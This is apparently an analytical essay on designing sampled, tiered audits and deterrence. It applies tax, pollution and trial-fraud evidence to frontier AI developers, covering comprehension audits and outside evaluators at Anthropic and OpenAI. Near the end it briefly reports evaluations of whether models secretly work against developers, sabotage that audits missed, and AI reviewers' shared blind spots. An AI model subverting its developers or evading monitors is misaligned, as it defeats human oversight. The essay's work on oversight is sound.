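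If an office doesn't keep the two apart, its reviewers may stop escalating. Suppose a reviewer thinks there is a probability $p$ that a case is flawed. Missing a flaw does harm $M$, and escalating a sound case does harm $H$ to the team. A reviewer who weighs the two will escalate only if $pM$ is greater than $(1-p)H$, which means

$$p > \frac{H}{H + M}$$

If missing a flaw is nine times as harmful as a false alarm, the reviewer escalates any case with more than a 10% chance of being flawed. Suppose the company then requires every escalated team to stop work until the deep audit is over. This triples $H$, the harm of a false alarm, and raises the threshold to 25%. In the invented office where 2% of cases were flawed, only about 11% of flags were correct, so a typical flag would no longer justify a deep audit. The trigger becomes stricter in practice although the written rule stays the same,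 as also happens when deep auditors are overbooked.

The office can avoid much of this by limiting the harm escalation does to a team that has done nothing wrong. The reviewer who flags a case shouldn't decide the penalty, and most work should continue during the deep audit unless there is a specific danger. The office can also compare reviewers who handle similar cases. If one escalates 10% of them and another 2%, a second reading of some of the cases each cleared would help show which reviewer is right. Serious penalties are still necessary for people who deceive auditors, partly as a deterrent, but the office should impose them only after the deception is proven.

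### How long a conclusion lasts

A finding about the past, such as that the script counted blank answers as correct after March, stays true whatever the company does next. But "this team now scores its models correctly" may stop being true the next time someone edits the script.

*Frontier AI Auditing* warns that an accurate conclusion about an AI system can become misleading in some respects within days or weeks. It therefore recommends that auditors attach their assumptions to each conclusion, and that the conclusion lapse automatically when a key assumption no longer holds. For the scoring script, the auditors could write that their conclusion applies to the current version, to tests with short written answers, and until 30 June at the latest. They need the conditions because a change the next day could make the conclusion worthless, and the date because a relevant change may go unnoticed.

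How long an audit's conclusions stay valid depends on their subject. Gomez and colleagues expect conclusions about a model's behaviour to go out of date fastest, because models change and people find new ways around their safeguards. Conclusions about access controls and logging last longer, and those about who may approve a release last longest. They put the average interval between major model releases at about 110 days, so an annual audit of a model would miss two or three releases. Even their rapid review takes six to eight weeks, so one that started on the day of a release would finish only 54 to 68 days before the next.

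More frequent audits would take more of the audited teams' time, so *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes different schedules for different parts of the audit: automated monitoring for settings that change constantly, a review after each major release or serious incident, and periodic deep assessments of governance and safety culture. When a conclusion lapses, auditors needn't repeat the whole deep audit. If someone edits the scoring script, the auditors can test it within an hour by running it on a stored set of answers with known scores, including some blank ones. If the team's leader and half of its engineers leave, the script may still be fine, but the auditors will have to interview the new people.

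## How audited teams respond to the audit

In the invented offices, the number of flawed cases stays the same whatever the auditors do. Real teams know that auditors may look at their work, and some respond by being more careful. Others only try to look careful, which often takes less effort.

### When cutting a corner pays

Economists usually treat the decision to break a rule as a gamble. Heyes (1998) gives the standard condition for a company that cares only about profit and doesn't mind risk. It obeys a rule if obeying costs no more than the penalty multiplied by the chance that the regulator detects a violation. For a team that gains $g$ by cutting a corner and loses $F$ if auditors catch it, which happens with probability $q$, the condition is

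$$qF \ge g$$

Suppose skipping a check of the training data saves a team one week. If auditors catch 5% of such shortcuts, being caught must set the team back at least 20 weeks for the check to be worthwhile. But in the hypothetical office that reviews 100 of 2,000 cases, 5% is only the chance of selection. Its focused reviews flag 60% of flawed cases and its deep audits confirm 80% of those, so the chance of being caught, $q$, is 2.4% and the loss must be about 42 weeks. Inspectors can also detect a violation without gathering enough evidence for a penalty (Heyes, 1994), which further lowers the chance that the team is penalized.

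Few companies would take ten months from a team for skipping a week's work, and reviewers who expected such a penalty might stop escalating cases. With a more realistic loss of four weeks, $q$ has to be 25%, and the office would need to review about 1,040 of the 2,000 cases.

The formula leaves out pride in the work, habit and fear of embarrassment, which keep many people honest when no auditor is likely to come. Bodkin and colleagues cite a 1996 experiment in which people who felt accountable for their decisions checked more and trusted automation less. They expect their audits to have a similar effect on researchers before any meeting. That is plausible, but the audits are still a proposal.

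### Putting offenders under closer watch

Some regulators get more compliance than the formula predicts. According to *Regulatory dealing*, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) rarely pursues the violations it observes, and the expected penalties are small compared with the cost of complying, yet firms comply much of the time. In 1988, the economist Winston Harrington suggested that firms comply because the regulator remembers their past behavior. *An Experimental Study of Compliance and Leverage in Auditing and Regulatory Enforcement* (Cason and Gangadharan, 2006) describes and tests his model.

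Firms start in an ordinary group with few inspections and low fines. If inspectors catch a firm breaking the rules, it moves to a watched group with more inspections and higher fines. It must pass an inspection to leave, and even then it may have to stay.

If we apply the experiment's numbers to research teams, with hours in place of dollars, careful work takes a team 20 hours a quarter.

| | Ordinary group | Watched group |
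|---|---|---|
| Chance of an audit each quarter | 20% | 50% |
| Loss if auditors catch a shortcut | 5 hours | 30 hours |
| Expected loss from a shortcut | 1 hour | 15 hours |
| Effect of the audit on the team's group | A team that fails moves to the watched group | A team that passes has a 90% chance of leaving |

Under the simple formula, no team would work carefully in either group, because both expected losses are below 20 hours. But a team in the watched group also has to think about later quarters. This example assumes a 90% chance after each quarter that the team and the auditors will deal with each other again. A team that cuts corners in the ordinary group and works carefully in the watched group can then expect to spend or lose a total of about 60 hours if it starts in the ordinary group and 88 if it starts in the watched one.

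For a watched team, careful work costs 5 hours more this quarter than a shortcut (20 hours instead of 15). In return, the team has a 45% chance of getting back to the group where its future costs are 28 hours lower. That chance is worth

$$0.9 \times 0.45 \times 28 \approx 11 \text{ hours}$$

so the team works carefully. Economists call this extra pressure *leverage*.

Teams in the ordinary group still cut corners, and in the long run about 69% of teams are in that group at any time. The other 31% work carefully, and the office achieves this while auditing only about 29% of teams a quarter. If it gave every team that same chance of an audit and always imposed the 30-hour loss, the expected loss would be 9 hours and no team would comply.

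Greenberg's *Avoiding tax avoidance* (1984) adds a third group, whose members the tax authority audits every time. Taxpayers caught cheating in the first group move to the second, and those caught in the second move to the third permanently. This threat is so severe that the authority needs only a few audits in the second group, where most taxpayers end up behaving honestly. In theory, the third group stays empty and the authority can reduce evasion as far as it likes on a fixed budget, as long as taxpayers care enough about the future.

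#### What the models assume

Both models depend on the team and the audit office dealing with each other repeatedly. In the two-group example, if the chance of another quarter were 40% instead of 90%, leaving the watched group would be worth only about 4 hours, and the team would take the shortcut. A team that expects to disband after a release is in much the same position, unless the office keeps records on people as well as teams.

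Inspections also have to be accurate. Cason and Gangadharan note that if auditors sometimes find honest taxpayers guilty, everyone eventually ends up in Greenberg's third group and the authority has to audit them all every time. In research, honest mistakes would have the same effect. An office should therefore let teams earn their way out of close supervision, even though that weakens the threat.

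The models also assume that the auditors know how much compliance costs. In *Enforcement leverage when penalties are restricted*, Raymond (1999) showed that Harrington's result doesn't necessarily hold when firms differ and the regulator doesn't know their costs. Auditors rarely know exactly how much time a shortcut saves.

#### Evidence from students and factories

Cason and Gangadharan had 114 students make 61 decisions each, in several versions of the two-group game. With the proportions in the table, the students broke the rules in 89% of their decisions in the ordinary group and 37% in the watched group, whereas the model predicts 100% and 0%. When passing an inspection gave them only a 10% chance of leaving the watched group, the violation rate there rose to 49%. Closer inspection deterred students, more so when they had a better chance of leaving the watched group, but they responded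 less sharply than the model predicts.

The EPA uses a similar system for air pollution, with higher fines and closer scrutiny for plants it designates "high priority violators". Blundell, Gowrisankaran and Langer (2018), in *Escalation of Scrutiny*, describe a Texas oil refinery that got this status in 2011 after a serious leak. In 2012, its fine for a minor release was twice as high as for similar earlier ones. It lost the status in 2013, after investing twice in pollution control.

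In the published version, Blundell, Gowrisankaran and Langer (2020) estimate that without this escalation, pollution damage would be 164% higher if total fines stayed the same, and fines would have to rise by 519% to keep damage constant. These figures come from a model of how plants decide to invest, not from a case where escalation was actually removed, but they suggest that a regulator can rely much less on fines if it takes plants' past records into account.

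#### Looking back as a deterrent

After a bad finding, auditors can check a team's future work or its past work. Cason and Gangadharan describe an earlier tax experiment that compared the two. Checking future periods produced less compliance, because people could cheat until an auditor caught them and then behave while the auditors were watching. When auditors checked past periods instead, it was too late for people to change what they had done.

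Reviewing a team's past work after one discovery greatly reduces the penalty needed to deter cutting corners. Suppose a team has cut the same corner in ten contributions, saving a week each time, and auditors draw 5% of contributions at random. There is a 40% chance that they draw at least one of the ten. If one discovery always leads to a look-back that finds all ten, the team can expect four penalties on average for its ten weeks of savings. A penalty of two and a half weeks per contribution is then enough to deter it, compared with 20 weeks without look-backs. Pollution inspectors usually can't measure last year's emissions, but auditors can check past contributions if the company has kept the old logs and code.

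### How teams get around an audit

#### Predictable selection

A team that knows it won't be audited this quarter has no chance of getting caught. If the office audits every team once before auditing any team again, each audited team then has a long period in which it knows it won't be audited. Making audited teams immediately eligible for random selection again prevents this, but some teams will then get two audits while others wait years for one.

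Selecting work by known signs of risk has a similar weakness. If auditors pick contributions with few human comments, a team can add unnecessary comments to avoid being picked. If auditors choose part of the sample at random, extra comments can't guarantee that a team avoids review, but auditors find fewer problems per hour, at least while the signs still work. The office could also keep its signs secret, but then honest teams couldn't learn from them or object to a bad one.

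#### Long notice

Environmental auditors in Gujarat schedule their visits to industrial plants in advance. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) points out that a plant can then turn on its pollution controls or run its boiler more gently on the day of the visit. A research team with a month's notice of an audit can likewise write documentation it should have written earlier.

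Unannounced audits prevent teams from changing their records before the auditors arrive, but they interrupt work, and the only person who understands the code may be away. A less disruptive compromise is to copy the records before announcing each audit, whether or not the auditors suspect deception. The team can still prepare its explanations, and the auditors can see what it changed after the notice. However, someone has to run the copying system and keep sensitive material safe.

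#### Preparation for the audit alone

Even without knowing the audit date, a team can keep a tidy folder for auditors that bears little resemblance to its actual work. It can also rehearse answers, or follow the rules for a fortnight and then stop. Auditors can counter this by choosing an ordinary week and asking for its records, and by making a short return visit. Both take auditors' time away from new cases, and the team has to store records it would otherwise delete.

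#### Work kept off the list

In each year of the Gujarat study, about three in ten of the plants that appeared to need an audit didn't file one. Some had closed or changed products. Others disputed that the rule applied to them or risked not filing, even though the regulator could shut them down and cut off their water and electricity. The experiment made audits more honest in half of the plants, but the number that filed didn't change by a statistically significant amount.

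Comparing the audit frame with computing records can reveal missing work, but deterring teams from hiding releases also depends on the penalty. If auditors review every listed release and catch 80% of the bad ones, but would discover only 10% of unlisted releases, the penalty for hiding a bad release has to be at least eight times the penalty for failing a review. Otherwise, a team can lower its expected penalty by hiding the release. A penalty that large is dangerous when a team has merely forgotten to fill in a form, so the office would have to establish intent, which takes a deep audit.

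#### Criteria met in form only

A team can easily satisfy a rule that a second person must approve each training run by choosing someone who approves everything. Standards that check procedures are especially vulnerable to this. According to Bodkin and colleagues, audits under ISO/IEC 42001, a certifiable standard for managing AI, check whether management processes exist but not whether staff understand their work.

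*Frontier AI Auditing* recommends letting auditors define their own measures instead of just confirming those a company has chosen. For example, an auditor could ask the second approver what would have made her refuse. But such questions need more experienced auditors, and results become harder to compare if the questions change every year. A reasonable compromise is to publish a rule's purpose, keep a few fixed checks for comparison, and vary the rest.

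### The auditor's incentives

Auditors may have their own reasons to report that all is well. In Gujarat, plants with high pollution potential have to hire and pay an auditor, who visits three times a year and sends the results to the regulator. Under the rules' safeguards, auditors could lose their licence for false reports and couldn't audit the same plant for more than three years in a row.

The safeguards didn't work. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees per audit, although a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, cost about 40,000. At the price plants paid, many auditors could not have taken all the measurements they reported. Auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for particulate matter, a harmful air pollutant, but independent repeat measurements showed that 59% did.

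Duflo and colleagues tried to change this with a two-year experiment on 473 plants. About half stayed in the usual system. For the others, the researchers changed four things:

- They assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
- They paid the auditors from a central pool, at a flat rate of 45,000 rupees in the first year.
- Independent engineers repeated 20% of the readings without warning, typically about ten days after the audit.
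- In the second year, they paid the more accurate half of auditors 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

An auditor who wants to hide a violation without drawing attention will report a figure slightly below the limit. The next table shows how many particulate readings fell between 75% and 100% of the limit.

| | Auditors' readings | Repeat readings |
|---|---|---|
| Usual system | 73% | 19% |
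| Reformed system | 39% | 14% |

Across all pollutants, the reform made auditors about 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading was within the limit. When the same auditor worked under both systems at once, they reported higher pollution at plants in the reformed system, so the difference came from the incentives rather than from recruiting more honest people. Yet 39% is still far above 14%, so some auditors kept inventing figures.

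The plants also cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations, mostly at the dirtiest plants, which were most at risk of penalties from the regulator. Doubling the regulator's own inspections in the same state improved compliance only slightly. Accurate reports that lead to severe penalties seem to have been more effective than extra inspections.

The experiment can't show which of the four changes mattered most, because the researchers introduced them together. Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes depend on each other. A plant could still bribe a randomly assigned auditor if nobody repeated the readings, and auditors would still gain from a reputation for leniency if they weren't randomly assigned. Repeat readings are a strong threat to an auditor who lies habitually. If an auditor has 15 plants, each with an independent 20% chance of a repeat visit, there is a 96% chance that at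 least one will be revisited.

Duflo and colleagues warn that the results may not apply to other sectors. Still, Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024) cite the experiment in *Public vs Private Bodies*, where they list independence among the key factors in effective auditing, including audits of advanced AI. An auditor employed by a university or company may also want to stay on good terms with the people she audits, or hope to join their team. An office can assign auditors at random and have someone repeat a fifth of the reviews. It would lose some expertise, since a statistician may end up auditing a hardware project, and it would need up to a fifth more review time.

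### Honest mistakes and deliberate deception

People also break rules without meaning to. Leviner, writing about tax, lists ignorance, confusion, poor record-keeping and bad professional advice among the causes. Penalties can encourage people to check their work, but they can't deter a mistake that a careful person doesn't know she is making. Sampling handles these honest errors well. They turn up in a random sample about as often as in the rest of the work, and because people don't hide mistakes they don't know about, the files usually contain the evidence. The team also has little reason to obstruct the auditors.

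Teams will report more of their own errors if reporting doesn't count heavily against them. *Self-Policing in a Targeted Enforcement Regime* (Stafford, 2008) models firms that commit both deliberate and accidental violations. In the model, when the regulator was more lenient in future towards firms that reported their own violations, firms audited themselves more, fixed more problems and disclosed more. An audit office could let a team that reports its own error stay out of the watched group. A dishonest team might confess to something trivial to earn goodwill, so the leniency should cover only the reported error.

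A deceiver can choose which case to falsify and what the auditors will find in the file. In the office that reviews 100 of 2,000 cases, a single falsified case has a 5% chance of selection. If a good forgery lowers the sensitivity of the focused review from 60% to 10%, and the deep audit still gets it right 80% of the time, the chance of confirming the deception is

$$0.05 \times 0.10 \times 0.80 = 0.4\%$$

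To deter someone who knows these odds, the loss from being caught would have to be 250 times the gain from cheating. Dismissal may be that large a loss to a person who has faked one minor result, but not to a person who expects the fake to make her career, or who wants to sabotage the company and leave.

It's hard to measure how often audits catch real fraud, because nobody can count undiscovered frauds. The best evidence comes from cases where somebody later learned the truth or knew it from the start. Site visits missed the fabricated patients in the stroke trial, and the 90-minute audits in the Redwood Research study were not significantly better than chance at spotting sabotage. Under Gujarat's usual system, auditors reported only about one in eight of the plants that were over the particulate limit, but those auditors were part of the deception. Ordinary audits did poorly in these cases,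 but none of the cases measures how well a long, deep audit with full access would do.

*Frontier AI Auditing* describes four assurance levels and says that auditors could rule out significant deception by a company only at the highest, which isn't yet feasible.

Doubling the routine reviews to 200 would raise the chance of confirming the single falsified case only from 0.4% to 0.8%. Auditors do better with evidence that the deceiver doesn't control, such as the central data checks that exposed the stroke trial, or a colleague who saw someone delete the results. A complaint from that colleague leads straight to a deep audit, so the case doesn't have to be drawn in the 5% sample and the forged file can't prevent escalation. If only one such colleague in ten speaks up, and the deep audit is as accurate as before, the chance of confirming the deception is 8%, or 20 times the original 0.4%. The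 office would also get some mistaken and malicious complaints, and it would have to protect people who complain in good faith, even if they turn out to be wrong.

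## Using the design inside a frontier AI developer

Bodkin and colleagues propose *comprehension audits*, in which auditors at AI developers check whether the people responsible for a piece of research understand it. The audits described so far mostly check whether work is sound. Bodkin's proposal is the most detailed one for sampled audits inside an AI developer, but nobody has tried it yet.

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all report that AI writes at least 75% of their new code. Anthropic has said that its model Claude "led" 26% of its research and development in August 2026. By Anthropic's definition, this means Claude did most of each task after a broad request, while a person supervised, corrected and approved the work. A person can do all of that without understanding the result. Bodkin and colleagues quote an Anthropic employee who described days when everything breaks and "I realize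 I have no idea what I've been up to anymore".

Their data from open-source projects suggest how this could happen without anyone becoming lazy. People still formally reviewed about 80% of code changes with no detectable AI use, the same share as in early 2024. But the median regular contributor submitted almost three times as much code. Reviewers may be writing as many comments as before but spreading them over more code, which would explain the fall in comments per line described earlier. The comparison is rough because the two measures cover different groups of people.

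Bodkin and colleagues also cite randomised experiments in which developers who used AI to learn a new programming library understood it less well and did not work much faster on average. The concern is plausible, but none of this proves that a team able to explain its work will build a safer model.

### How a comprehension audit would work

#### From monitoring to the meeting

The auditors would need as much technical knowledge as the people they question. They would spend about two weeks learning how the company works, then follow its projects through the approval gates, code repositories and computing records described earlier. They would also read transcripts of researchers working with AI agents for signs that the researchers were paying attention, such as giving concrete instructions and questioning the output. The auditors would rotate periodically so that no team always faces the same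 people.

Each quarter, the auditors could do a fixed number of audits, with a limit on how much time each unit must spend on them. They would select some work at random and some because it is important, new, or looks poorly supervised.

The auditors would then prepare by reading the design documents, code, results and records of decisions, without telling the people responsible for the work. Any auditor who helped build or supervise the work has to step aside. This stage is the closest the proposal comes to a focused review. If the auditors didn't draw the case at random, and the records show that people were clearly engaged or that little could go wrong, they may stop there and write a screening report. Careless screening can't fail good work, though it can let bad work through.

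If the auditors want a meeting, they notify the unit, which proposes who will attend. The auditors compare the names with the history of the work. They can insist on someone who did a large part of it and disregard someone who did none. The meeting has to be soon enough after the notice that nobody can learn the material first, though Bodkin and colleagues don't specify how many days that is.

The meeting resembles a thesis defence and lasts at most about ninety minutes. Auditors ask what the contribution does, why the team designed it that way, how it fails and what changed along the way. The researchers may use AI to find a file or display a chart, but not to analyse anything or compose an answer. They must also say if they learned something only after finishing the work, because the audit is about what they understood at the time. The auditors may use AI to prepare too, but they must conduct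 the meeting and justify the grade from their own understanding.

At least one person in the room needs to be able to answer questions about each important aspect, but it can be a different person for each. If the expert on a system has left the company, the people continuing the work get a set period to relearn the system. Bodkin and colleagues suggest two months for important systems.

#### Grades and consequences

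| Grade | When auditors give it | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Pass | Someone can answer every question about design, code and process, and someone knows the findings well enough | Optional recommendations |
| Conditional pass | The gap is in a less critical part, or a departed colleague left it | A manager has to close the gap by a deadline, and a short follow-up audit checks it |
| Failure | The team doesn't understand something important, or has many smaller gaps in a central part | Dependent releases stop until auditors have verified the remedy, and an executive is responsible for it |

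The release hold covers internal use as well as public release. After repeated failures, or a failure in a critical system, the unit would lose its authority to release anything. The company would also have to withdraw affected releases and add safeguards.

The team can correct factual errors in the draft report and appeal the grade to an audit review board. Restrictions stay in place during an appeal. The board may order a second audit but should rely mainly on the record of the first meeting, since the team would have more time to study before a new one.

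The hold follows a failed audit rather than a suspicion, so an auditor can call a meeting without stopping anyone's work. That avoids the problem of reviewers who stop escalating because escalation is itself a punishment. Auditors could instead feel pressure when they choose the grade. If a failure would delay a major release and a conditional pass wouldn't, an auditor with doubts has a strong reason to judge the gap "less critical". The company's own engineering and research leaders have to enforce the hold, and the auditors only monitor whether they do. A chief executive who wanted to release the model anyway could probably do so, though it would lead to an unfavourable report.

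#### A failure and a pass

Bodkin and colleagues illustrate the grades with two fictional cases. In the first, a team has built software that tries many training settings, scores each resulting model and automatically sends the best one to a queue that other teams use. AI agents wrote about 70% of the code. The code passed all automated tests and someone had reviewed every pull request, but the auditors noticed that the team was merging three times as much code as before while comments per line fell.

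The team explains the overall design well. Then an auditor asks how the score treats a run that stops early, and the team leader answers that the software excludes it. When the auditor asks to see where, another engineer opens the code and finds that it fills in the missing results with the median of the completed runs. A run that stopped early could therefore beat runs that finished. Nobody in the room knows whether that has happened, and the team fails.

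A follow-up question revealed this, and a fixed questionnaire would probably have missed it. The case also lacks a second tier, since the team itself has to find out whether a faulty model reached the queue and the auditors return only to verify the remedy. In a full tiered audit, a failed meeting would lead to a deep audit of the queue and of the work other teams based on it.

In the second case, an engineer sees a benchmark score move by six points, reruns the test on another machine and reports the second result. He can list the likely causes and explain why he didn't investigate further, but he can't justify discarding the first result and never logged the problem in the bug tracker. The team passes with recommendations because the engineer understands what he did and what was wrong with it.

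Bodkin and colleagues want to keep poor judgement separate from lack of understanding, so that the grades measure one thing and teams have less reason to hide mistakes. That is reasonable, but someone who can explain his work well can still distort a release decision by picking the more convenient of two results. An office that used comprehension audits as its only check would miss this. It would do better to treat the discarded result as an escalation trigger and have someone else rerun the test.

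#### Objections and replies

Nobody fully understands why large AI models behave as they do, so everyone would fail a strict test of understanding. Bodkin and colleagues reply that researchers don't have to know more about a model's inner workings than the rest of the industry does. This answers the objection, but it also lets a team pass when nobody understands the most dangerous part of its work.

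A team could cram or rehearse, but the short notice and unexpected questions should make this hard. Auditors can also compare what people say with notes and messages from the time. Teams may respond by producing more notes, which AI can write in seconds, so follow-up questions are probably better protection than this comparison.

Researchers might become scapegoats for a company that pushed them to delegate more and more to AI. The proposal makes understanding the team's shared duty, puts managers in charge of the remedy, and forbids disciplining researchers or giving them worse performance reviews because of a failed audit. These rules would help, but colleagues whose release is on hold will still know whose audit meeting went badly.

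Another objection is that AI could review AI's work, so people needn't understand it. Bodkin and colleagues answer that nobody has shown such review to be adequate, and that people should keep overseeing the work until somebody makes a strong case that it is safe to stop. They accept AI as an additional check. The disagreement is about who bears the burden of proof. AI reviewers shared blind spots in the tests described earlier, which supports putting the burden on those who want to remove human oversight.

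The hardest objection is that the auditors may not want to find problems. Internal auditors may face pressure from managers before a release, and outside auditors may depend on the company for money or access. Competition could also lead companies to weaken the audits over time. Bodkin and colleagues see mandatory audits by an outside auditor the company doesn't choose as a strong remedy. They acknowledge that few organisations have the expertise, and that most of those rely on the voluntary cooperation of a handful of AI companies.

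#### The proposed pilot

The pilot would involve two full-time outside auditors for about three months and 22 audits, roughly two a week. The roughly 1,000 auditor hours, or 45 per audit, include monitoring and preparation as well as the meetings. The company would contribute about 150 hours. Most of these are for the meetings, with four people attending each for ninety minutes:

$$22 \times 4 \times 1.5 = 132 \text{ hours}$$

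The estimate leaves out training the auditors and setting up their access. Even so, the audited staff would give up less than four working weeks in total, so the main constraint is finding auditors.

If 10% of contributions would fail an audit, the pilot's 22 audits have a 90% chance of including at least one failure. If 5% would fail, the chance is 68%. If all 22 passed, the auditors could conclude with 95% confidence only that the failure rate was below about 13%.

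The company wouldn't have to stop any work because of a bad grade. Bodkin and colleagues expect outright failures to be rare, so they would also count smaller gaps in knowledge. They admit that if the auditors found few gaps, the pilot wouldn't show whether the researchers understood their work or the audits had missed the gaps. Planting defects is harder here than in a document, because someone would have to pretend not to understand her own work. A possible substitute is to include a few people who only read the documentation the day before and see whether the auditors notice.

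One of the pilot's success criteria is that two auditors, grading separately, agree on at least 90% of the ratings for each topic. This could be too easy to meet, because two auditors who each passed a random 95% of topics would still agree about 90% of the time. A better measure would be how often the second auditor also finds a gap when the first one does.

If the company produces 2,000 contributions a quarter, as in the earlier budget example, the pilot would cover 1.1% of them. Auditing all of them at the same pace would take about 180 full-time auditors.

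### Other designs for AI developers

*Frontier AI Auditing* proposes auditing the whole company, including its models and software, computing hardware, and decision-making, because a weakness in one can undo a strength in another. The audits would cover misuse, unintended behaviour, information security, and social harms such as addiction to AI. The paper also recommends reviews after major releases and serious incidents, which are a form of escalation but don't depend on sampling the company's research.

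Gomez and colleagues describe an internal audit department that reports to the board and would draw up an annual plan of what to audit, based on risk. In other industries, internal auditors typically audit high-risk areas every year, moderate ones every one to two years and low-risk ones every two to three. Gomez and colleagues suggest quarterly audits for the most dangerous areas or after a major incident, on top of the rapid reviews described earlier.

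Audits of an AI developer can examine its models, the technical systems around them, and its governance. Governance audits are the cheapest but can miss what happens in practice. The credit agency Equifax had documented policies for handling risks before its 2017 data breach, yet it left a known vulnerability unpatched. An audit office that sampled only policies and meeting minutes could miss a similar gap at an AI developer.

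Under Scher's plan for enforcing a ban on certain AI research, resident auditors would follow up on findings from the AI screening described earlier. The screening covers everything people put in the repositories, so there is no sampling error.

| Proposal | How work comes under review | What leads to a closer look |
|---|---|---|
| Bodkin and colleagues | Some at random, some by risk | Weak signs of understanding lead to a meeting, and failures to follow-up and stricter consequences |
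| *Frontier AI Auditing* | Periodic assessment of the company, with continuous monitoring | A major release or serious incident |
| Gomez and colleagues | An annual plan based on risk | An incident or unexpected change |
| Scher | AI screens all code | A suspicious result from the screening or an inspection |

Of these proposals, only the comprehension audits both draw some cases at random and decide case by case which of the others need the longer examination. They still don't fully match the tiered design, because randomly drawn cases go straight to the meeting and a failed meeting doesn't automatically lead to a deep audit of the work. The other proposals would be easy to combine with sampling. For example, an internal audit department could put 20 randomly chosen training runs in its annual plan.

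### What companies had agreed to by late 2026

AI developers have used outside testers for years, usually to examine a particular model or claim. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) presents these tests as a way to validate safety claims and protect against blind spots. In September 2026, after the Hugging Face breach, Anthropic and OpenAI both promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company with access similar to employees', but the arrangements that followed differ considerably.

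#### Anthropic

Six employees of METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, now have Anthropic laptops, office space and about the same access to internal systems as the company's own risk assessment teams. They can't access customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* of October 2026. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings about risks, incidents or the company's practices, but it can require narrowly defined redactions. METR may publicly question these redactions without revealing the redacted material.

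UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that Anthropic also encourages its staff to share information with METR as they would with colleagues working on the same risks. This could bring in tips that sampling would miss.

Anthropic gives evaluators one of three levels of access, and METR has the highest. Evaluators at the lowest level do narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those at the middle level get more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions. The levels describe Anthropic's relationship with an evaluator, so a suspicious case doesn't move up a level as it would in a tiered audit.

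SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, is at the lowest level. It is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, after publishing a pilot review of the previous one. Anthropic is also working on an arrangement for Faculty, the AI business of the consultancy Accenture, to evaluate models, try to provoke bad behaviour from them, and assess whether they behave as intended. CNA describes the partnerships other than METR's as early-stage, with more limited access and publication rights.

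#### OpenAI

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November 2026, names four assessors. Their tasks and terms, as the newsletter thezvi quotes or summarises them, are as follows:

| Assessor | What it examines | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months; two public reports |
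| METR | Bad behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far | Sets its own priorities within that run; a second study, on monitoring, still needs agreement on its scope |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks, with about eight more intended in early 2027; can't publish results about internal-only models |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, but Goodfire will publish some findings |

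Reinforcement learning trains a model by having it attempt tasks and rewarding it for doing well. METR can sample the saved versions of the model, its recorded attempts and the monitoring alerts. This is sampling within one large case, much as the National Cancer Institute's research groups sample participants within a hospital. But the results won't describe OpenAI's other runs, because this run is the largest and OpenAI and METR agreed on it in advance.

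A random sample could still be very informative within that run. If METR drew 30,000 recorded attempts at random and found no bad behaviour, the upper limit on the rate of bad behaviour would be about one in 10,000, by the rule of three. Nobody can read 30,000 attempts in a few weeks, so METR would need AI to read most of them, and the limit would be higher if the AI missed some of the bad ones.

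Apollo will work in two stages based on its research questions. It will assess four claims: that training didn't reward subversion, that strong tests don't provoke it, that models haven't attempted it during internal use, and that their reasoning would reveal it. Each claim needs a deep study. An evaluator could test the claim about internal use with a tiered audit, briefly checking a random sample of internal sessions and examining the suspicious ones at length.

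According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI says assessors can get model checkpoints, source code, training data, monitoring systems and documentation, depending on the evaluation, and can talk to the researchers and engineers responsible. OpenAI considers this deep access. Critics accept that it is useful but say it isn't what OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September.

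#### Who may speak to whom

Critics have focused on the assessors' conversations with staff. Under Apollo's terms, OpenAI approves in advance which employees the assessors may speak to. The assessors must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with anyone else who approaches them, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR, the station's source, that no assessor can read the company's internal Slack messages and that only two of the four seem free to talk to employees at all.

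Apollo also can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how that limits its conclusions. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable.

OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded assessments exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Assessors can ask to speak to people who aren't on the approved list, which is enough if they already know which engineer to ask. But this does little for an employee who has seen something wrong and doesn't want her employer to know she reported it.

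In the earlier example of a single well-forged case, a complaint route that one colleague in ten would use was 20 times as likely as routine reviews to expose the deception. If having to involve the company cut that share to one in 100, the route would be only twice as likely to expose it. The safest fix would be to let any employee contact the assessors privately. METR proposed in October that developers allow private staff interviews, and Anthropic's arrangement seems closer to this.

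thezvi reports that three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired, and who had worked closely with METR on its report about the Hugging Face breach, think the new terms make it easy for OpenAI to hide things. The company had ostensibly dismissed them for sharing information inappropriately in an outside collaboration. Whether or not the dismissals were justified, the remaining staff may now be more cautious about what they tell an assessor.

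#### Who pays, who chooses and who publishes

METR says on its *Featured Research* page that it accepts no payment for its work with AI companies, though Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have given it access and *tokens*, the units by which companies measure and charge for use of their models. Taking no payment removes the most obvious conflict of interest, but METR still depends on access that a company can refuse to renew. This is a weaker form of the problem that Gujarat's factory auditors had.

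So far this hasn't stopped METR from publishing criticism. In its review of an Anthropic report on the risks of automated AI research, METR (2026) wrote that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Among other things, METR thought that a staff survey Anthropic relied on had too small a sample and questions too coarse to reveal much about the overall risk. Publishing this disagreement is good evidence that METR was independent on that occasion. It is weaker evidence of how METR, or a less established evaluator, would act when a billion-dollar release was at stake.

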